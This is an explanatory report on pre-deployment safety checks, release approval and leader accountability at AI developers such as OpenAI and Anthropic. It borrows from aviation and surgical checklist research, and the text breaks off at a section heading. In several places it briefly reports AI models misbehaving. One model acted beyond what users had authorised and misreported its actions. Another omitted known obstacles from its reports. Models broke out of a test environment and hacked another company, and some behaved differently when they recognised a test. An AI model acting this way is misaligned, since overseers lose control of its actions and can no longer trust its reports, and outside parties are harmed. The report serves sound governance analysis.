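# Pre-deployment safety checklists and leader accountability at AI developers: how they work and how well

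## What a pre-deployment safety check is and what it means for one to work

A pre-deployment safety check is a condition that someone at an AI developer must confirm, with evidence, before the company releases a model or gives more people access to it. Typical conditions are that testers have measured how far the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, that its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, and that a named person has approved the release. Leaders matter because they set the launch dates, choose who may stop a launch, and can ask to see the evidence. AI developers publish little about how their staff carry out these checks, so much of the measured evidence comes from other hazardous work, above all surgery and aviation.

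OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without coming back for instructions, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also better at its job because it was less prone to stop before finishing a task, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance that persistence against staying within permitted scope (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

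Before anyone can make such a decision, somebody has to answer some awkward questions:

- Which behaviours are bad enough to stop a launch, and did anyone write that down before the results came in?
- Did the testers use the version that customers would get, with the tools it would have?
- How much worse than the previous model is too much worse?
- Who can call off an October launch, and what do they see before they choose?

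The third question is hard to answer. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2, and the commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. So a model can be released despite some decline in honest reporting. An outsider who knows only the two outcomes cannot tell where OpenAI drew the line between them.

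### The terms and how they fit together

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. All twelve policies include some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party, but only nine contain conditions for halting a deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Seven state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

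OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold could open up new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the 2025 wording may change, but the company still used both thresholds for GPT-6.2 that November.

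A checklist is a fixed written list of conditions that people check at a set time. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organizations, publishes something close to one in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). Under "Pre-Deployment" it has two headings for frontier models with restricted access. The first covers internal safety evaluation, with reviewers from several disciplines and a written record of methods, results and limitations. The second covers red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and calls for independent outside experts as well as the developer's own staff. These lines describe good practice, but to use one such as "address identified risks" as a check, a developer would still have to decide which risks it covers, what counts as addressing them, and who confirms that this has been done.

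A gate is a point in development that a model may not pass until it meets named checks and someone approves. Gates can apply during research and training as well as at public launch. In August 2026, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

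A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, use inside the company, each tracked capability, safeguards, and threat modelling (working out how somebody might misuse the model or how it might go wrong).

The release of GPT-6.2 shows how these parts work together. OpenAI had set the conditions in its framework. Its staff then evaluated the two GPT-6.2 models against the framework's thresholds and concluded that both were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and that the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also High for self-improvement. The gate was the framework's rule that OpenAI could not release models with these ratings without matching safeguards. OpenAI then published the findings and safeguards in the card.

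A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Staff can complete a checklist without anyone having explained why its items, taken together, are sufficient, but a safety case must include that explanation. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. However, it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, which already use them.

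### Deployment starts inside the company

Deployment includes a developer's own use of a model, which starts long before the public launch and already carries risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own protections. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

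METR argues that a safety check made only before public release comes too late for some dangers. Testing just before launch makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can cause harm before it is released. Someone may steal it as soon as it exists, or an employee may misuse it. During training or internal use, it may also act as an agent and pursue goals that nobody gave it. Theft is the hardest of these risks to remove, because a company can switch off a public service or stop internal use, but ending training does not by itself prevent the model from being stolen. METR still considers pre-release testing probably necessary, but says developers should at minimum test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

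In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. No check at the public launch could have prevented that. OpenAI conceded in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

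However, some of the best safety evidence comes from internal use itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. That seems right, but it supports small and closely watched first steps, not unchecked internal use. In practice, each widening of access, from a training environment to a few employees, then to all staff, selected customers and the public, is a separate occasion for checks.

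### Five links between a written check and less harm

People who call a check "effective" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

1. The check exists. The developer has written down the condition and the moment at which someone must confirm it.
2. Someone recorded it as done. The share of checks marked as done in the paperwork is recorded completion.
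3. Someone really did it. The share that an observer, a recording or a log confirms is observed completion.
4. It could change the decision. A bad result would have reached a person with the power to stop or delay the release, in time, and that person would have been willing to act on it.
5. It reduced harm, compared with what would have happened without it.

The order is not perfectly strict, because a careful team may do a check and forget to fill in the form. But a check that nobody did cannot inform a decision, even if the form is filled in.

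Suppose a developer has a 30-line release checklist, and line 14 requires a reviewer from outside the model's team to read 200 transcripts of the release version at work and list every case in which it acted without permission. Before launch, the reviewer initials the line, completing the checklist. But the access log shows that she opened only eleven transcripts, all from a version three weeks older, because a colleague had assured her that little had changed since. The first two links hold, because the check exists and the record is complete, but the third fails. An auditor who read only the checklist could not detect this failure, and the executive approved the launch believing there was evidence about permissions when there was almost none.

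The evidence extends further along the chain for GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests produced bad results and OpenAI changed its plans, which is good evidence for the fourth link, at least on that occasion. The fifth link is much less certain. Nobody can observe the harm the model would have done after an October launch, and OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so the risks of holding and working on it did not end with the cancellation.

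Even a check that staff carry out in full may produce the wrong result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's evaluations as proxies, since it cannot put a model in every possible situation. One worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found such a gap, but in an unexpected direction. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models but less reliable for predicting how often any one model would misbehave.

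### Where the evidence comes from

Developers' own documents, such as frameworks and system cards, are the most plentiful source. They are good evidence that checks exist and of what the developer chose to report, but weaker evidence that staff did the work as described, because the company being assessed wrote them.

Incidents are strong evidence that checks were missing or failed, but they are a skewed sample. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, developers have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California's attorney general counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble and what the checks caught beforehand.

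Outside reviews are the third source. OpenAI includes summaries of some third-party assessments in its system cards and supports assessors in publishing more, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. In November 2026 it also signed agreements with four organisations to work inside the company (announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, another assessor, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. The claims it will test include that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

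The terms limit what the public will learn. Zvi quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

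These assessments come closest to direct observation among the sources here, but they mainly examine the models, safeguards and monitoring. None of the documents, incident accounts or assessments above is a study in which an observer watched staff at a frontier developer go through a release checklist and compared what they did with what they recorded. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a study. Researchers have done this kind of work in surgery, which is why this report relies so heavily on surgical evidence.

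The fourth source is other industries, including research on high-reliability organisations (HROs), which are organisations that do hazardous, complex work for long periods with very few serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, developed the idea from field studies they began in the 1980s. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant to learn how organisations in which one mistake could kill many people went so long without a disaster. They had picked organisations with good records, which leaves open whether less safe ones had the same habits. Applying their findings to AI also assumes that the work is similar enough. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and learns at once when a landing goes wrong, while a developer releases a handful of major models a year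 and may learn of a failure months later. A short Alignment Forum entry on HROs makes the same point about feedback and adds that the jobs differ too, but it was written by an AI model and so carries little weight as a source.

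## Who reviews and approves an AI model before release

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision to release a model or delegates it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other named officer share that decision. Safety staff at both companies first gather and debate the evidence, and a board oversees the decision. Neither company's published procedure includes government approval.

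### OpenAI: an advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides

According to OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Staff test both the model and its safeguards at each stage. The reviews have to check different things because the protections change between stages. During research, when staff are least sure how a model will behave, they rely mostly on monitoring and on sandboxing, which means running the model in a closed environment. Once employees or customers have access, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the product.

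The post is vague about who does the reviewing. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Read strictly, that would let a team decide that a model is safe enough for employees to use without review by either body. The sentence may just be loosely drafted, and OpenAI may send every important case to the SAG, but an outsider cannot tell.

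OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of 15 April 2025, has firmer rules. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and also agents that only employees use if they represent a substantial advance in capability. A significant change to an existing model can count too, such as letting outsiders download its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The SAG settles unclear cases. The path then runs as follows:

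1. Staff run automated tests. For each one, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests a dangerous capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.
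3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, how much risk remains, and any weaknesses in the evidence.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive or a designated person makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.
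6. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it.

At step 2, the SAG weighs the test scores with everything else it knows, including how good the tests were. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, which is sensible because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Since the scores alone do not decide the outcome, the group's judgement and independence matter a great deal.

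The SAG cannot veto or "filibuster" a decision under the framework, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without its participation. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. So members who may have to advise the chief executive against a launch depend on that same person for their seats. OpenAI says it chose short terms to combine fresh perspectives with continuity, but they also make it easy to drop an inconvenient member by letting the term expire.

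**Example – the advisers and the chief executive disagree**

A week before a launch, the SAG finds that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks fail too often. It recommends releasing the model only to vetted security companies. The chief executive believes the remaining risk is acceptable and releases it to everyone.

The framework requires OpenAI to document the SAG's recommendation and reasoning. Employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive material, and can report a launch they think breaks the framework's rule on sufficient safeguards. The committee can request the documents and the board can order a change, but the framework does not require the board to review the decision before the launch. Unless someone alerts the directors in time, they may reverse the decision only after customers have the model. In *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promises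 the full board periodic safety briefings, but these would help only if one took place between the decision and the launch.

Some staff can stop work without going up this chain. OpenAI monitors its more capable models when they use tools in training and evaluation, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Help Net Security reports that alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is valuable because a team that is unsure what happened does not have to persuade anyone before pausing. IT之家 adds that a "control room" can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction.

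OpenAI applies a similar rule to capability ratings. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so without waiting for a final answer it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It also committed to asking government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. This goes beyond the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside testing and, if so, promises it only when "available and feasible".

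Parts of that framework are now out of date, and much of it dates from 2023, as Free Press Journal notes. The rewritten version does not seem to have appeared by early December, though OpenAI could have changed its internal practice in the meantime.

The delay matters because OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It also committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. It has since rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and released them. OpenAI may regard the stricter rules from August as the required specification. If so, the specification is scattered across posts and system cards, and an employee could not look up exactly what a Critical model must pass in the public framework.

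### Anthropic: two officers decide, and the board usually hears afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to report on risk mainly on a regular schedule rather than at each release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that it thinks pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A new release does not automatically require a new Risk Report, but when Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

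In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what it knows about its models' abilities and behaviour, and what protections it has and how well they work. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misalignment as a series of numbered claims, a format close to a safety case. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also has a section on review before internal deployment and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment.

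Subject experts inside the company draft the report, ask colleagues to find its weak points, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on the deployment and development plans that depend on it. They have to send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only after deciding. The Trust is a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

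The policy has no tie-break for the two officers. Since both must approve, it seems that either can block.

Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway. Requiring extra approval makes sense here because the argument can justify releasing a model that the company itself considers dangerous. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO make that judgment first, which gives them some control over whether the board gets a vote.

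Besides approving models, the RSO checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, interprets unclear wording and receives reports of breaches. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an announcement from October 2024, named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, to the post, though he may no longer hold it. A co-founder is hard to push aside and can talk to the chief executive as a near equal, but one who runs research also has plenty of reasons to want the next model released. Anthropic does require that a board member be among the people who receive any complaint about the RSO.

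Outside reviewers join the process late, if at all. Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar. The trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained both powers in April, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

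Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the two officers have already approved the report. Anthropic hopes to hold the review earlier, before the board and the trust consider the report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the effect of this timing. METR published it on 5 November, but it covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. That finding is useful for the next decision but came too late for the one METR was reviewing.

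The "highly capable" rule has recently become more important and harder to interpret. The threshold concerns AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the filing is about the company's research and the system card is about a single model.

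However, the duty to commission an outside review applies to reports that cover a model over the threshold. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold as a company and still not have to commission a review, but on a broader reading, its next heavily redacted Risk Report will need one.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to delaying if it could not. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

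The company's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would therefore not stop developing a model it had classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

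Anthropic's one remaining commitment to delay applies if the company has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic may also pause at any other time. It did so in November, when it postponed the initial training of its next model to January after raising its safety and security requirements (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

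Under the old policy, the people who approve models had to decide whether the company had met the standard of protection specified for a model that crossed a capability threshold. Since the rewrite, they have to decide whether an argument is strong enough and whether the benefits are worth the risk. It is much harder to show that they got these judgments wrong.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says that everything now depends on trusting Anthropic because it can change the contents at any time. This seems fair about the release decision but less convincing about the procedure, since reports at fixed intervals, two approvals, and notice to the board and the trust are specific enough for someone to check. Zvi counts the Risk Reports and the points at which named officers and boards can refuse among the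 parts that matter most. GovAI sees another benefit in that Anthropic now has a way to state publicly that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to go ahead.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

These four companies have also published safety frameworks. The versions described here date from 2025, so their current rules may differ.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. When a model comes near such a level, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council review the company's response. The framework lists these councils only as examples and does not specify which would decide on a given model,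 or who on it would have the final say. Google issued a new version in September 2025.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework is clearer on this point. Staff prepare a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Meta's framework from the same month puts more weight on fixed consequences. It requires the company to withhold a model at the "high" risk level and stop development if a model reaches the "critical" level. In August 2025 xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each main area of danger, but that role involves continuing responsibility for a risk and may not include a say over the launch.

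### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

Both columns follow the written policies. OpenAI's practice has probably moved on since April 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and date | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| What triggers a review | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent (even if only staff use it), or a significant change to an existing model | Every three to six months; also a significantly more capable release, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
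| Evidence required | Capabilities Report; for a model over a threshold, a Safeguards Report as well | Risk Report on threats, abilities, protections, remaining risk and benefits; a separate analysis for models that arrive between reports |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
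| Who else can stop a release | The board may reverse the decision | The board and the trust, by withholding approval, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| What the company publishes | Scope and results of tests, reasons for deployment, and safeguards for models above High, with redactions | Risk Report with redactions marked, plus analyses of individual models |

OpenAI's board can intervene in any decision but is not required to review any. Anthropic's board must be told about every approved Risk Report, usually after the approval, and the policy gives it a vote in one kind of case. Directors may also have powers beyond those in a company's safety policy, under company law or the company's own constitution.

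### What laws and agreements require before release

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise. The law also gives public bodies powers to verify companies' claims, and it is meant to produce evidence for better laws later.

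The statute requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The law sets no minimum standard for the results, so a company could comply and still release a model that many experts would have held back, provided it followed its own framework and described its findings truthfully.

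Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public, and a Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it will do so. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's Safety and Security chapter into a model policy that a developer could adapt. In METR's version, the developer has to:

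- complete a full risk assessment, and write a report on the model, before putting it on the market
- go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty
- repeat the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions
- run lighter tests along the way, for example before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it.

METR does not claim that its draft complies fully with the Code, and the timing of the lighter tests is only a suggestion.

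The Code also covers responsibility inside the company, which METR's draft divides into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. Oversight means supervising the whole process, ownership means managing a particular risk, support means helping with and monitoring that work, and assurance means having someone separate check that it all works. This division is meant to keep each team from assuming that another has dealt with a problem. The company still chooses who fills each role.

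OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (undated) makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Before deploying a model, OpenAI also writes down why it considers the risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This is useful because anyone who reviews the model six months later can see what to check.

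OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, also covers smaller disasters than the company's own Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, so a danger too small for the Preparedness Framework can still need an assessment. For the details of who approves a deployment, OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that one group of people handles both.

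The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise without legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI presents the accord as already having some effect. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the embedded assessments it announced in November support its commitments under the accord.

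### Duties on the company and duties on a person

SB 53, the EU Code and the accord all place their duties on the developer. If OpenAI fails to publish a transparency report, the California penalty falls on OpenAI, and no executive is personally liable under that provision. The EU Code comes closest to reaching individuals, since a company that signs it must allocate responsibility for risks internally, but that duty also falls on the company.

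The duties that fall on a particular person come from the developers' own policies. OpenAI's chief executive has to make or delegate the decision, and Anthropic's chief executive and RSO have to approve the Risk Report. These duties pass to whoever holds the post next, and the companies can rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and RSO propose changes to the policy that binds them, but the board has to approve the changes after consulting the trust.

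SB 53 may not close this gap. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so skipping an approver named in that framework would be a breach, but the named roles are mostly in other documents. OpenAI's legal framework leaves decision-making to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It is unclear whether a court would treat the chief executive's approval as part of what the company legally promised, and the answer may depend on how closely the documents refer to each other.

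Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. His proposals for legislation, as Mathur reports them, would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its release, or even its internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. None of the five principles, as Mathur describes them, would make a named executive personally responsible for a release.

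## Choosing and wording the checks

The people who approve a release can act only on what the checks reveal, so a vague check can mislead even a careful executive. The writer of a checklist must decide which steps to include and how many, when staff will stop to go through them, and whether staff read each line before or after doing the step. Most of the guidance on these choices comes from aviation and surgery, where teams go through the same list repeatedly.

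### Which steps to include

Airlines had used checklists for decades when Degani and Wiener (1990) looked for research on how to write them and found hardly any. For their NASA report, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, they watched 42 crews at one US airline over 72 flights, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. Investigators had recently named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three US crashes within 15 months. In two of them, the crew took off without extending the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed.

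Some people in the industry wanted the checklist to include nearly every step in setting up the aircraft. Others wanted only the critical steps, because pilots may rush or skip a long list. They disagreed even about the shoulder harness, which one side considered critical and the other thought pilots would fasten anyway. One airline's checklist for the Boeing 757 had 50 items between engine start and takeoff, while another's had 13.

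Degani and Wiener lean towards the shorter list, but they admit that it can miss a wrong setting and is hard to defend after a crash. They did not compare accident rates for long and short lists, because most accident reports did not show what kind of checklist error had occurred. Their advice is expert judgement based on observation and does not prove that a 13-item list is safer than a 50-item one.

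Boeing's rule for the 757 checklist was to include a step only if leaving it out would directly harm normal operation. Boeing also left out anything the onboard computer would warn about. Omitting those steps is risky, since the automatic takeoff warnings failed in both crashes in which crews tried to take off without extending the flaps. An AI developer could make the same mistake by dropping a manual check because a script already blocks the release of untested models. The script can replace the manual check only if someone regularly tests it.

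Lists also grow for bad reasons. Degani and Wiener found that legal departments always wanted to add a doubtful item, and that some managers used the checklist as a "dumping site" to show that they had dealt with a problem. One airline used the 757's "no smoking" sign, which lit up automatically when the landing gear came down, as the signal for flight attendants to prepare for landing. After two landings with attendants still standing in the aisle, a government inspector made the pilots switch the sign on by hand and added a line to their checklist, which gave the pilots another task during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

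AI developers had plenty of incidents in 2026 that could lead them to add lines to their checklists. Before adding a line after an incident, a developer should ask whether a technical fix would remove the danger. Frequent changes also cause problems. One commuter airline changed its checklist seven times in the first five months of 1987, and accident investigators thought this might have confused its crews. AI developers must change their tests as models improve, but they can keep the tests in a separate plan so that the release checklist stays mostly the same.

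The 2009 version of the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, known allergies, and the count of sponges and needles. It leaves out most of what a surgical team does. When hospitals adapt the list, WHO's implementation manual advises them to keep each part to five to nine items and about a minute, choose critical steps that other safeguards do not cover well, and tie every item to a specific action.

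The right length also depends on how often people use the list. Pilots on short routes went through theirs three to ten times a day, and those at one airline with 81 items before takeoff worried that crews were getting careless. Pilots on long routes used theirs once or twice a day and objected less to a long list, partly because it might be their last chance to catch a mistake before crossing an ocean. If AI staff react the same way, they may put up with 30 lines for a major release a few times a year. A company may start a test environment thousands of times, so the checks there need to be very few or automatic.

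### When to stop, and whether to read first

WHO's checklist has three pause points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Each comes just before a step that is hard to undo, or at the last easy moment to correct a mistake. Airlines place their checks similarly. According to figures cited by Degani and Wiener, takeoff, approach and landing made up 27% of the average flight but 76% of accidents that destroyed the aircraft.

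A developer's equivalent moments come before a test begins, before employees get access, and before customers get access. Releasing a model's weights needs its own pause because nobody can recall them afterwards. One long checklist on launch day would come too late for most of these moments, and staff would feel pressure to rush through it. Checks on the model itself can also come too early, because engineers may still change it afterwards.

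People can go through a checklist in two ways. In read-do, they read each line and do that step before moving to the next. In do-confirm, they work from memory or their usual plan, then stop and use the list to confirm that they did the important parts. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the WHO programme behind the surgical checklist, popularised these names in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). Degani and Wiener call the first method a "do-list" and the second "challenge-response".

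Do-confirm gives a crew two chances to get a setting right. After the crew has made the settings, one pilot reads out each item, both look at it, and the other states its position. Read-do has no second look, so a pilot who is interrupted can miss a step without anyone noticing. Most airlines in the study preferred do-confirm or a mixture of the two, with read-do for jobs such as starting the engines.

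For an AI release, do-confirm seems the better choice, because weeks of testing come before the decision and someone other than the tester can then review the evidence. Read-do would suit an unfamiliar or urgent job, such as withdrawing a model from customers at night. The comparison with a cockpit is limited, because pilots can check a lever in a second, while a reviewer may need days to check test results. Staff therefore have to gather and read the evidence before they meet to confirm the list, or they will only be confirming that a colleague said it was fine.

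### Wording an item so that it can fail

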